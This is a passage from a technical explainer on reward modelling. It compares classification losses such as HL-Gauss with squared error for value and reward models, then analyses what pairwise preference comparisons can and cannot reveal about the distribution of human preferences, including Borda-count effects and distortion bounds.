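The gradients on the two scores are equal and opposite, so together they form a vector of length $\sqrt{2}\,(1-\sigma(\Delta))$. This is always below $\sqrt{2}$, the limit that Palenicek and colleagues proved for histograms. This limit doesn't apply to the gradients on the network's weights. In the last layer, the gradient is $\sigma(\Delta)-1$ times the difference between the two responses' features, so it can be large if that difference is large.

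The bound limits the damage from labeling mistakes. If a person clicks the wrong button on a pair that the model separates by 10 points, the gradient on the score difference is only slightly larger than it would be for the same mistake on a pair separated by 3.

A model trained on ratings with squared error doesn't have this automatic limit, but the known rating scale provides a similar one. On a scale from 1 to 5, a prediction within the range can be off by at most 4, and rescaling the ratings to run from 0 to 1 reduces that maximum to 1. In a game, a better policy can raise the correct value far above the network's current estimate. Ratings leave less room for such jumps, so replacing squared error solves a smaller problem.

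However, the Bradley-Terry loss lacks two properties of HL-Gauss. It cannot smooth across neighbouring values, which seemed to matter on Atari, because a comparison has only two outcomes. It also gives the network no definite target. Its gradient never quite reaches zero, so if everyone prefers the same response, the loss keeps falling as the scores move further apart.

### Regression with fixed targets

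Supervised regression offers evidence on whether a model trained on fixed ratings would benefit from classification. Imani and colleagues tested HL-Gauss on four datasets: the CT images, song release years, hourly bike rentals, and a telecommunications problem called Pole. The table shows the average absolute error on new data.

| Training method | CT images | Song year | Bike rentals | Pole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
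| Squared error | 0.176 | 6.02 | 31.0 | 1.13 |
| Squared error, clipped gradients | 0.148 | 6.01 | 29.4 | 1.07 |
| Squared error on the mean of a softmax histogram | 0.122 | 6.00 | 29.5 | 0.99 |
| Absolute error | 0.162 | 5.67 | 27.6 | 0.94 |
| Cross-entropy, two-hot targets | 0.103 | 5.92 | 26.2 | 0.74 |
| Cross-entropy, HL-Gauss targets | 0.098 | 5.90 | 25.5 | 0.71 |

Training with HL-Gauss gave a lower error than training with squared error on all four datasets, so classification can help even when the targets do not change. Two-hot did almost as well as HL-Gauss, unlike on Atari, which suggests that the extra smoothing matters less when targets are fixed. Rounding explains most of the earlier failure of one-bin targets on the CT images. One-bin targets round each number to the centre of a bin, and switching to two-hot targets, which preserve the number exactly, alone cut the error from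 0.335 to 0.103.

The advantage is less consistent for the root mean squared error, which gives large mistakes more weight. By this measure, HL-Gauss was clearly better on bike rentals (43.7 compared with 48.2) and slightly better on songs, but its average was slightly worse than squared error's on the CT images and Pole. In the 2018 experiments in *Improving Regression Performance with Distributional Losses*, however, HL-Gauss was clearly better on the CT images by this measure too (0.200 compared with 0.295). HL-Gauss therefore seems to reduce typical errors more reliably than large ones.

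Both studies attribute the gain mainly to easier optimization. The 2024 study found that HL-Gauss reduced the training error faster and had steadier gradients. On the CT images and Pole, it also cut the final training error by more than half. The other two datasets fit this explanation less well. On bike rentals, the two losses ended with almost the same training error, 14.5 and 14.3, yet HL-Gauss had an 18% lower error on new data. On songs, HL-Gauss generalized better even though its training error was slightly higher than that of squared error. Imani and colleagues describe their optimization results as preliminary.

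Large gradients also explain only part of the difference. Clipping them produced about a third of HL-Gauss's improvement on the CT images and bike rentals, and about 15% on Pole.

The tests of features are harder to interpret. In the experiment with random, fixed features, the error on the CT images was 9.31 with squared error and 2.73 with HL-Gauss. With fixed features, squared error trains one weighted sum, while HL-Gauss trains 100 and combines them through a softmax, so HL-Gauss can represent many more functions. The gap in error therefore doesn't show that HL-Gauss is easier to optimize. Both training problems are convex, so neither method can get stuck in a poor local minimum, although one may still converge slowly.

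Another test swapped the features. Squared error did badly with features from an HL-Gauss network (error 2.54), while HL-Gauss did well with features from a squared-error network (error 0.19). This also fits the idea that HL-Gauss has a more flexible output layer. A reward model has less need for that flexibility if training can adjust the whole network beneath the output layer.

Extra outputs alone don't explain the gain. In the 2018 experiments, Imani and White gave a squared-error network 100 outputs, all trained to predict the same number from different starting weights. Even the best of these outputs, chosen using the test data, reduced the error only from 0.191 to 0.184.

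### Which fixed targets favour classification

Imani and colleagues also trained a network on 500 points of the curve $\sin(\alpha x) + \beta$, with fixed, noiseless targets. HL-Gauss learned much faster than squared error when the curve oscillated rapidly (large $\alpha$). Raising the curve by 10 slowed learning with squared error but didn't affect HL-Gauss. A developer who trains on ratings can remove such an offset by subtracting the average rating. Rapid oscillation is harder to remove, and it could have a counterpart in language, where changing one word can make a correct answer wrong.

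Human ratings are also noisy. When the researchers replaced some of the training targets with random numbers, HL-Gauss lost less accuracy than squared error but more than absolute error. However, minimizing absolute error means predicting the median, which is a drawback for ratings. If 60% of people rate a response 5 and the rest rate it 1, the median is 5, while the mean is 3.4. HL-Gauss, like squared error, estimates the mean.

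The benefit also depends on the kind of network. In forecasts of the oil temperature in electricity transformers, HL-Gauss usually helped recurrent networks but made a simple linear model much worse. With a small neural transformer, the type of network behind most language models, training with squared error gave a lower average error on all four datasets, although most of these differences were within the uncertainty. HL-Gauss may therefore not help a reward model, even if it helps other networks.

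### Learning chess from fixed evaluations

A transformer did benefit from classification in a much larger experiment on chess. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained networks to imitate the chess engine Stockfish 16. They had Stockfish estimate the probability of winning after every legal move in positions from 10 million human games, with 50 milliseconds per move. This produced about 15 billion fixed targets. The network learned to predict them without searching ahead and played by choosing the move with the highest predicted value.

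One experiment compared three losses using a network with 9 million parameters. The two classification losses divided the win probability into bins. One put the whole target in a single bin, and the other used HL-Gauss to smooth it across neighboring bins.

| Loss | Puzzles solved | Best move chosen | Rank correlation with Stockfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 80.8% | 58.9% | 0.240 |
| Cross-entropy, one bin | 80.6% | 61.9% | 0.257 |
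| Cross-entropy, HL-Gauss | 82.0% | 61.8% | 0.257 |

The difference in puzzles solved is too small to mean much, since the test used only 1,000 puzzles. Three runs that appear to share the same default settings solved between 82.0% and 83.8% of them. The same three runs chose the best move in 61.8% to 63.4% of positions, so the gap of about 3 points on that measure between squared error and either classification loss is more likely to be real. Smoothing hardly affected how often a run chose the best move.

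Smoothing mattered more in larger networks. Farebrother and colleagues repeated the experiment with networks of up to 270 million parameters, comparing HL-Gauss with one-bin targets but not with squared error. The largest HL-Gauss network solved more puzzles than its one-bin counterpart. It nearly matched AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, even though AlphaZero used tree search.

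Cross-entropy helped the chess networks even though they learned from fixed targets, with no bootstrapping and no changing policy. This seems to conflict with the offline SARSA experiment, where HL-Gauss lost most of its advantage over squared error once the policy was fixed. The results may differ because chess requires finer distinctions. Two moves may differ by only one percentage point in win probability. Squared error penalizes a mistake of that size very little, while cross-entropy with narrow bins can penalize it heavily.

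A prediction experiment on Atari supports a similar distinction. Imani and colleagues recorded the play of a trained Rainbow agent, calculated the returns it received, and trained networks to predict them. The policy and the targets stayed fixed. Networks trained with HL-Gauss had lower errors than those trained with squared error in most of the 55 games analysed, though the statistical evidence was stronger for typical errors than for root mean squared error.

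This result is compatible with the SARSA experiment because the two measured different things. A better prediction improves an agent's score only if it changes which action the agent chooses. In Atari, the best action may often be clear enough that a modest gain in accuracy doesn't change the choice. A reward model sometimes has to rank very similar responses, as a chess network has to rank similar moves, so classification may somewhat improve a reward model trained on ratings, even with fixed targets. If the model learns from comparisons instead, the Bradley-Terry loss already uses classification to distinguish the responses.

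### Critics during language-model training

The conditions of the games partly hold again when a language model trains against a reward model. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for this stage, trains a critic alongside the language model to estimate the expected final score of each unfinished response. PPO then makes choices more likely if they led to a higher score than the critic's estimate, and less likely if they led to a lower one.

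Suppose a language model completes a half-written solution correctly 30% of the time, and 70% of the time after further training. The critic's target for the same half-written solution then rises from 0.3 to 0.7. PPO also commonly bootstraps by blending the observed score with the critic's own estimates from later in the text. Developers can avoid bootstrapping by using only observed scores, but they can't stop the target from moving while the language model keeps learning.

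A PPO critic still differs from DQN in that it evaluates the choices the language model actually makes, so it avoids the overestimation that comes from picking the highest of several estimates. HL-Gauss would therefore help PPO critics less if it helped Q-learning mainly by limiting overestimation, but the benefit could carry over if it helped mainly by coping with a changing policy.

The range of the reward also matters. With scores of 0 and 1, a prediction in that range can never be off by more than 1, so squared error can't produce very large gradients at the output. Reward-model scores have no such limits, and they tend to rise as the language model is trained to increase them. Cross-entropy would be more useful for these scores, but the developer would have to choose a histogram range that still fits them later in training.

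The gains that *Start Classifying* found with binary rewards favour the optimization explanation for language models too.

### A critic with a fixed target

Some developers avoid the moving target. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *$Q\sharp$*, used a small critic to guide a language model without changing the language model's weights. Their objective was the usual one of a high reward with a penalty for diverging from the reference model. Generating text is deterministic in one useful sense, since adding a given word to a given text always produces the same new text. This makes it possible to calculate the value of a choice $y$ after text $x$ under the best policy from the reference model's own completions:

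$$Q^*(x,y) = \eta \ln \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{R/\eta} \mid x,y\right]$$

Here $R$ is the final reward and $\eta$ is the strength of the penalty, which earlier formulas called $\beta$. The correct value of a given choice stays fixed because the reference model never changes. Training needs only a record of the rewards the reference model's completions received, so it can do without bootstrapping. The inputs do change, because the guided model writes the beginnings of later responses and the reference model completes them.

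The formula also makes decisions depend directly on the reward distribution. Suppose one choice always leads to a reward of 0.1, while the other leads to a reward of 1 in 5% of the reference model's completions and 0 in the rest. The first choice has the higher average, 0.1 against 0.05, but with $\eta = 0.1$ the formula gives 0.1 and 0.70, which strongly favours the second. This is because a guided model can steer towards the successful 5% instead of completing its response at random. Steering incurs a penalty of about 0.30, which leaves 0.70 of the reward.

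The objective is still average reward minus a penalty, so this is different from risk-seeking. With binary rewards, the critic can calculate the value from the probability of success alone. With the continuous scores of a reward model, it needs more information about the distribution. Two choices with the same average score can have different values if one sometimes leads to an excellent response. The formula gives the most weight to the highest scores, including those of responses that the reward model overrates.

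Zhou and colleagues compared cross-entropy with squared error on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (school arithmetic) and the harder MATH. The guided models solved 82.3% of the GSM8K validation problems and 67.4% of the MATH ones with cross-entropy, compared with 81.4% and 65.4% with squared error. These differences are uncertain because the validation sets were only a tenth of the original training sets. Since rewards were 0 or 1, the result is evidence that the cross-entropy loss helps when the correct value is fixed, but not that a richer distribution helps. A second round of training, on responses that the guided model began, raised the cross-entropy results to 83.5% and 68.5%.

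### Other critics for language models and robots

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, also trained a critic on completions from a fixed model. They cut solutions to mathematics problems at random points, had a small language model finish them, and labelled each result as correct, incorrect or too long to finish. After filtering, they had 2.5 million examples. They trained the critic to predict the three labels with a cross-entropy loss and used its probability of "correct" as the value. During search, the language model wrote several continuations at a time, and the search procedure kept those with the highest values.

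Search with this critic averaged 45.7% accuracy on four mathematics competitions. Search with a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same dataset averaged 42.3%, and a simple majority vote among the same number of answers averaged 39.7%. Both trained models used a classification loss, so the loss can't explain why the critic did better. The form of the labels may matter more, because the critic learned how likely each solution was to succeed, while a Bradley-Terry model learns only how solutions compare. Wang and colleagues combined the final answers by a weighted vote, and a probability of success is a more natural weight than a score with no fixed zero.

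In *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence uses the same approach for a robot controller that learns from experience. The critic outputs probabilities for a set of value bins, and the controller uses the mean of this histogram. The critic learns from the returns in the recorded data instead of bootstrapping. The data are human demonstrations at first and also include the robot's own attempts in later rounds, so the critic's target shifts between rounds as the mixture changes. The company acknowledges that a Q-learning-style critic would be better in principle, but found its own "simple and highly reliable". This shows that a histogram critic can be practical without bootstrapping, but not that it works because of the histogram.

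*DVPO* (2025) goes further by using the shape of the distribution. Its critic learns a distribution of values for each word or word fragment. Training shrinks the lower tail to reduce the effect of misleadingly bad feedback, and widens the upper tail to preserve variety in what the language model tries. With noisy feedback, it did better than PPO in dialogue, mathematics and science questions. The improvement could come from learning the distribution, reshaping its tails, or both. Testing the same critic without changing the tails would help separate the two.

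A training method without a critic can't get any of these gains. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular alternative to PPO, generates several responses to the same prompt and subtracts the group's average score from each response's score. If four responses score 2, 3, 3 and 4, the average is 3, so training discourages the first response and encourages the last. The original method also divides these differences by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so it uses the spread of outcomes, but it measures that spread from the sampled responses instead of training a network to predict it. When human preferences are the goal, GRPO still needs a source of scores, so it could benefit from a reward model that represents disagreement between people.

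## What preference comparisons can reveal about a distribution

An Atari agent observes the rewards it is trying to predict. If an action gives a reward of 0 in half of the attempts and 2.2 in the other half, a histogram of the rewards approaches the true distribution as attempts accumulate. A reward model trained on comparisons learns only from which option won each one. Different distributions of scores can explain the same winners equally well, and then no amount of such data can distinguish them, so statisticians say that the data do not *identify* the distribution.

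### What the spread could mean

Suppose response A beats response B in 60% of comparisons. Each person may be inconsistent and pick A about 60% of the time. Or people may disagree, with 60% of them always picking A. The choice may also depend on information the reward model isn't given. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the model's input. One of its examples is a dataset that mixes judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness without labeling which is which. The paper also counts a person's identity and random errors of judgment as hidden context.

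Distributional preference learning (DPL) gives each response a distribution of scores to describe the effect of hidden context. Like a return distribution, it may stay wide even with unlimited data, because it doesn't measure how uncertain the model's estimates are.

One person's judgments often seem to be inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined how the same annotators, the people who label the data, scored similar prompts. In the PRISM dataset, the median annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of their similar pairs. In another dataset, PluriHarms, the median annotator did so on about a third. Similar prompts aren't identical, so some of these differences may be deliberate, but they are too frequent to treat every split vote as a disagreement between people.

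### Strength of preference

Suppose that 60% of people prefer A by 1 unit of utility, 40% prefer B by 10 units, and everyone always picks the response they prefer. A wins 60% of comparisons, but B's mean utility is higher by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4. If instead 60% prefer A by 10 and 40% prefer B by 1, A still wins 60% of comparisons, but now A's mean utility is higher by 5.6. The win rate is also the same if every person picks A with 60% probability. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when comparisons depend on hidden context, such as who is choosing, no method can always rank responses by mean utility, even with unlimited data.

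"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" gives the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Training the chatbot with a reward model based on users' choices would make it mention the grant less often, which would greatly harm the minority who need it.

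Goals other than maximizing mean utility can also be reasonable. Mean utility assumes that one unit of utility means the same for everyone, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. But to make that choice deliberately, a developer needs to know how strong the preferences are.

Inconsistent choices can reveal something about how strongly people hold their preferences. Suppose each person follows their own Bradley-Terry model, with 60% preferring A by 1 and 40% preferring B by 10. The majority picks A 73% of the time and the minority almost never does, so A wins only 44% of comparisons and the data correctly favour B. But because the minority already almost never picks A, raising its preference from 10 to 100 leaves A's win rate at 44%. With a majority of 70%, A wins 51% of comparisons although B's mean utility is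 higher by 2.3. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) uses a similar 70/30 example to show that the harm from following the comparisons has no upper limit.

### Noise or disagreement

People may also have no preference but have to choose because the interface offers only two buttons. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, include this possibility in their analysis. The following populations all give A a win rate of 60%:

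| Population | Two people disagree | One person disagrees with their own earlier answer | Would choose "no preference" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% always pick A, 40% always pick B | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone picks A 60% of the time | 48% | 48% | 0% |
| 20% always pick A, 80% have no preference and guess | 48% | 40% | 80% |

A developer could distinguish these populations by asking the same people twice, but not by collecting more anonymous votes. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the gap between the first two columns measures *persistent disagreement*, the part that comes from stable differences between people. A "no preference" button reveals the last column, so a developer needs both the button and repeated questions to measure persistent disagreement and missing preferences.

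The proof assumes that a person's two answers are linked only by that person's stable preference. Someone who remembers their first answer and repeats it would seem more certain than they are.

A developer should average out noise, but stable disagreement may require personalized answers, and missing preferences may require a clarifying question. In simulations by Saravanan and colleagues, a rule based only on anonymous comparisons selected among these three actions about as well as random choice.

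Repeating a comparison does not necessarily reveal how strongly someone prefers an option, because a person who always picks B could prefer it by 1 or by 10 units of utility. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) notes that if people follow the Bradley-Terry model, enough repetitions would reveal each person's utilities up to a constant. But a person who prefers B by 10 picks A only about once in 22,000 comparisons, so nobody could measure such a preference this way in practice.

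### Scale, spacing and correlation

One version of DPL gives each response a normal distribution of scores. If A's scores have mean $\mu_A$ and standard deviation $s_A$, and B's have $\mu_B$ and $s_B$, the model's probability that A wins is

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

If two responses have independent, normally distributed scores with means 1 apart and standard deviations of 1, the response with the higher mean wins with probability $\Phi(1/\sqrt{2})$, or 76%. Doubling the gap and both standard deviations gives $\Phi(2/\sqrt{8})$, which is also 76%. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number never changes the win probabilities, so comparisons alone can't determine the scale of the scores. The Bradley-Terry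 model avoids this problem by fixing the amount of noise, which sets the unit for the scores.

Fang and colleagues solve it by also asking whether each response passes two fixed quality thresholds. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 2. A response with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 passes them 84% and 16% of the time. One with mean 2 and standard deviation 2 passes them 84% and 50% of the time. The lower threshold alone can't separate the two responses, but both together determine the standard deviation:

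$$s = \frac{t_2 - t_1}{\Phi^{-1}(q_1) - \Phi^{-1}(q_2)}$$

Here $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the thresholds and $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the pass rates. For the second response, this is (2 − 0)/(1 − 0) = 2. Existing datasets often lack such labels, so Fang and colleagues generated them with other reward models or with language model judges. The spread they recover may therefore partly reflect those models rather than human disagreement.

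The other version of DPL gives each response probabilities on fixed, evenly spaced levels, as C51 does for returns, but its loss depends only on which response has the higher level. Suppose response A is always at the middle of three levels, and response B is at the bottom with probability 0.6 and at the top with probability 0.4. A wins 60% of the time. A has the higher mean if the levels are 0, 1 and 2 (1 compared with 0.8), but B does if they are 0, 1 and 10 (4 compared with 1). The loss is the same in both cases, so the designer's choice of levels can decide which response has the higher mean.

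Both versions treat the scores of the two responses as independent. Suppose half of all readers love both responses A and B, the other half hate both, and everyone finds A slightly better. A wins every comparison, so the data don't show that readers disagree about how good the responses are.

In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) prove that pairwise comparisons can't identify correlations between the rewards of different responses in a normal model, even when the zero and unit of the reward scale are fixed. Asking people to choose the best of three responses can identify them. Suppose A and A′ are nearly identical, B is unrelated to them, and all three have the same mean. Every pair splits 50:50, but B wins half of the three-way choices, whereas three unrelated responses with the same distribution would each win a third. *Open Problems in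 Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites a related result by Chidambaram and colleagues that two-way choices can mix the preferences of different groups, and that separating them requires extra structure or richer feedback.

Even three-way choices can't show that some readers like everything more than others do, because adding the same amount to all of a person's scores never changes their choice. Scores for different kinds of text may also lack a common scale. *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that if people compare poems only with poems and code only with code, the data give no basis for comparing a poem's score with a program's.

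A win rate may not even reflect quality. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models the log-odds of a choice as the reward difference multiplied by the person's attention, plus a default tendency towards one response. If attention is 1, a 60% win rate for A (log-odds of 0.41) could come from someone who values A more by 0.41, or from someone who values B more by 1 but has a default of 1.41 towards A, perhaps because A appears first. The paper proves that any set of rewards can fit the data if the defaults are unrestricted, so neither a larger model nor more comparisons would solve the problem.

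This also makes the model's epistemic uncertainty harder to measure. Developers often estimate it from the disagreement among several trained models, much as the exploring agents used disagreement among several output layers. But two reward models with normally distributed scores can differ by a factor of 2 in every score and fit the comparisons equally well, and more data of the same kind wouldn't reduce that difference.

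### Borda count

An ordinary reward model gives each response a single score, so it has to combine conflicting preferences somehow. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it ranks responses by their *Borda count*, the average probability of beating a randomly chosen response. The name comes from a voting rule. Their proof uses three responses to show how the result can differ from mean utility. The last column, added here, shows the scores from fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the same win rates, with C set to 0:

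| Response | Utility | Mean utility | Win rates | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 for 60% of people, 0 for the rest | 6 | 60% against B, 60% against C | 0.57 | 1.03 |
| B | 3 for 90% of people, 1 for the rest | 2.8 | 40% against A, 90% against C | 0.60 | 1.17 |
| C | 2 for everyone | 2 | 40% against A, 10% against B | 0.33 | 0 |

The Borda count treats a comparison of a response with itself as half a win. A has by far the highest mean utility, and most people prefer it to B. B still gets the highest score because it beats C so often. The fitted model predicts that B beats A 54% of the time, but B actually beats A 40% of the time.

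This happens because training converges to scores at which each response's predicted wins, added up over all its opponents, equal its actual wins. A higher score means more predicted wins, so the response with the most actual wins gets the highest score. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model that can give each response any score.

People can exploit this rule by answering dishonestly. In the example, the 60% who love A also prefer B to C. If they all claimed to prefer C to B, B's win rate against C would fall from 90% to 30%, and A would get the highest score.

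Borda count ranks responses by mean utility if people's deviations from the mean are independent across responses and have the same distribution for each response. This condition excludes cases where some responses divide people more than others, which is when a distributional reward model is most useful.

Borda count also depends on which responses people compare. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) shows that direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same problem. In one example, half of the users value three responses at 6, 1 and 4, and the other half value them at 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest mean value. DPO ranks it above the first when the third makes up 2% of the sampled responses, but below the first when the third makes up 4%. The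 users' preferences are the same in both cases, and more data would not remove the effect.

Shirali and colleagues estimated preferences from the answers to 1,519 questions in 19 Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons could change the Borda ranking for 20% of the questions and the top answer for 9%. They calculated the comparisons from a choice model instead of collecting them from people, so these percentages don't measure how often real training goes wrong.

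### The cost in average utility

Gölz and colleagues measure how much average utility a training method can lose by learning from comparisons. They define *distortion* as the best possible average utility divided by the average utility that the method achieves, in the worst case. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a person prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(x) - u(y)))$, so a higher $\beta$ means more consistent choices. If each person answers only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

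$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

For $\beta = 10$ this is about 5, so even the best method may achieve only a fifth of the possible average utility.

The proof uses a population in which a small minority strongly wants one response. Suppose that $\beta = 10$ and that 4.8% of people value A at 1 and every other response at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and every other response at 0.01. Comparisons between any two responses then split 50:50, so a method can find A only by luck, even though A's average utility of 0.048 is five times that of any other response.

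For large $\beta$, standard reinforcement learning from human feedback has a worst-case distortion of at least about $\beta$, twice the unavoidable amount. If the language model must also stay close to a reference model, the distortion can grow exponentially with $\beta$. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats on average, and its distortion never exceeds the unavoidable amount. Typical losses may be much smaller, but the comparison shows that some of the worst-case loss comes from the training method rather than the data.

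Aouad and colleagues get a better result by assuming that people's deviations from the mean are symmetric. Of two responses, the one with the higher mean utility then wins most comparisons between them. Standard training can still get the order wrong because it gives less weight to people with strong preferences. Under simplifying assumptions, each person's weight is the average of $p(1-p)$ over all pairs of responses, where $p$ is their probability of picking the first response. A pair in which the person's utilities differ by 1 contributes 0.20 to this average, and one in which they differ by 10 contributes 0.00005.

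The proposed remedy replaces cross-entropy with a loss that depends only on whether the model ranks each pair as the person did. In simulations with artificial personas based on real people, this reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. It would also rank A first in the Borda example. It wouldn't help when 60% prefer A by 1 and 40% prefer B by 10, because those preferences aren't symmetric.

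### Data that reveal more

Several votes on the same pair measure its win rate directly. With one vote per pair, the model has to estimate the win rate from similar pairs. To learn how much people's rewards differ, a developer also needs to know which answers came from the same person. Shirali and colleagues prove that the usual kind of estimator, which minimizes an average loss over the data, can't recover the variance of people's reward differences from anonymous comparisons. Pairs of answers from the same person allow an approximation:

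$$\mathrm{Var}(g) \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{\sigma'(\bar g)^2}$$

The variance of $g$ across people is approximately $\mathrm{Var}(p)/\sigma'(\bar g)^2$, where $g$ is a person's reward difference between A and B, $\bar g$ is its average, $p$ is the person's probability of picking A, and $\sigma'$ is the slope of the logistic function. This approximation works well for mild disagreement but can be far off when some people have strong preferences. If 60% of people prefer A by 1 and 40% prefer B by 1, it estimates the variance as 0.84, and the true value is 0.96. If the 40% instead prefer B by 10, the estimate is 131, but the true value is 29.

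A developer who knows annotators' identities can also group them and collect a label from every group. Suppose one group prefers A by 1 and an equally large group prefers B by 10. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the labels from both groups favor B 27% of the time and A 0.003% of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is $e^9$, and dividing the exponent by the number of groups gives 4.5, B's true lead in mean utility. This calculation ignores every case in which the groups disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three groups, any loss that trains the language model directly must discard those cases if it is to reliably find the best policy. Training a separate reward model for each group and averaging their scores uses all the data, but requires more training and storage.

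Ratings are closer than comparisons to what a game agent observes. Because Dorka trains on ratings, the method can use quantile regression as QR-DQN does. Many recent datasets contain ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness, and their creators derive comparisons from these ratings, which discards the size of the differences. But ratings can also be ambiguous, because one person's 4 may be another's 5, and a scale that ends at 5 can't show how much higher someone would have rated a response. If each response has only one rating, the learned spread also includes differences between responses that the model can't tell apart.

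### When partial knowledge is enough

A developer may not need to know the true distribution. If only the scale of a normal model is unknown, the developer can still rank responses by a low quantile, because doubling every mean and standard deviation also doubles every quantile and leaves the ranking unchanged. Suppose response X has mean 2 and standard deviation 2, and response Y has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. Their 10% quantiles are about −0.56 and 0.36, so a cautious developer would pick Y at either scale.

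Some other cautious rules do depend on the scale. Dorka uses the average of $-e^{-\lambda r}$, where $r$ is the reward. For normal distributions, this ranks responses by $\mu - \lambda s^2/2$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, X scores 1 and Y scores 0.94. Doubling all rewards reverses the order, with X scoring 0 and Y scoring 1.75. The rule makes sense for Dorka's model because ratings fix the scale. With comparisons alone, the scale would be arbitrary, and so would the degree of caution.

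DPL's summary measure for a whole dataset is also unaffected by scale. It is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between the responses' means:

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mu)}{\mathrm{Var}(\mu) + \mathbb{E}[s^2]}$$

A low value suggests that hidden context matters a great deal, though not which kind.

Comparisons sometimes also show which of two responses has the wider spread. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) cites a condition found by He and Natenzon. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, A beats C 80% of the time, and B beats C 60% of the time. C is the weakest response, so A should beat C more often than it beats B. Since A beats C less often, the comparison with C must be noisier than the comparison with B. In a normal model with independent scores, this means C has a larger standard deviation than B.

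For some purposes, reward models only need to match how annotators' votes split. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trains a set of reward functions so that the share preferring response A to response B matches the share of annotators who do. If 60% of annotators prefer A, six out of ten functions would too. Each function can then be used to train its own language model, and the method doesn't require knowing who cast which vote. But the functions would also split six to four if all annotators were alike and each chose A 60% of the time, so they don't necessarily represent real groups of people.

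A rough measure of spread can also help find responses that divide people. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that distributional reward models can identify these responses, while single-score models give similar rewards whether or not annotators agree. The study used datasets in which several annotators judged the same responses, and these contain more information than single anonymous votes.

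Partial knowledge of the distribution is not enough when the right decision depends on what causes the spread. A cautious reward model might give a low score to a joke that offends 40% of readers and to a correct but difficult proof that readers judge inconsistently. The developer probably wants to penalize only the joke. Asking some of the same readers to judge both responses again would help distinguish disagreement between readers from inconsistency in each reader's own judgments.

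## Experiments with distributional reward models

A distributional reward model could be worth training even if it gets the spread of opinion partly wrong. Learning a distribution might improve the average score, as it did in games, or a rough measure of spread might be enough to avoid some bad responses. Researchers have tested both ideas, often on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks. Each task has a prompt and two responses, and a reward model gets it right by scoring the better response higher. Because every task has one correct answer, RewardBench can show whether a distribution improves the average score, but not whether its spread matches real disagreement.

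### Regression, comparison and classification

If the optimization explanation also holds for reward models, cross-entropy should beat squared error when both learn from the same judgments. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the closest comparisons. Annotators rated two responses to each prompt on a five-point scale, then marked one as slightly better, better or much better than the other. The researchers trained the same language model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, on either the ratings or the preferences.

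Two of their losses use the strength of the preference, $m$, which is 1, 2 or 3. With $\Delta$ again the score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, they are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta - m), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{scaled}} = -m\log\sigma(\Delta)$$

Suppose the chosen response is much better ($m = 3$) but its reward is only 1 higher than the rejected response's. The ordinary Bradley-Terry gradient has size 0.27, the margin raises it to 0.88, and scaling raises it to 0.81. When the reward is 5 higher, the margin loss still has a gradient of 0.12, while the scaled loss has a gradient of only 0.02.

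| Training method | Labels | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, helpfulness only | Ratings | 93.0% |
| Squared error, five attributes | Ratings | 92.4% |
| Bradley-Terry | Direction of preference | 91.5% |
| Bradley-Terry with margin | Direction and strength | 91.5% |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | Direction and strength | 92.7% |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry, started from the helpfulness model | Ratings, direction and strength | 93.7% |

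Squared error beat the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss by 1.5 points, the opposite of what the optimization explanation predicts. The scaled loss removed most of this difference, so the ratings probably helped because they show how much better a response is, rather than because squared error is easier to minimize. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues likewise conclude that the method matters less than using all the information in the annotations.

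Ratings and preferences also complement each other. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. This may be why the model trained on both kinds of label did best.

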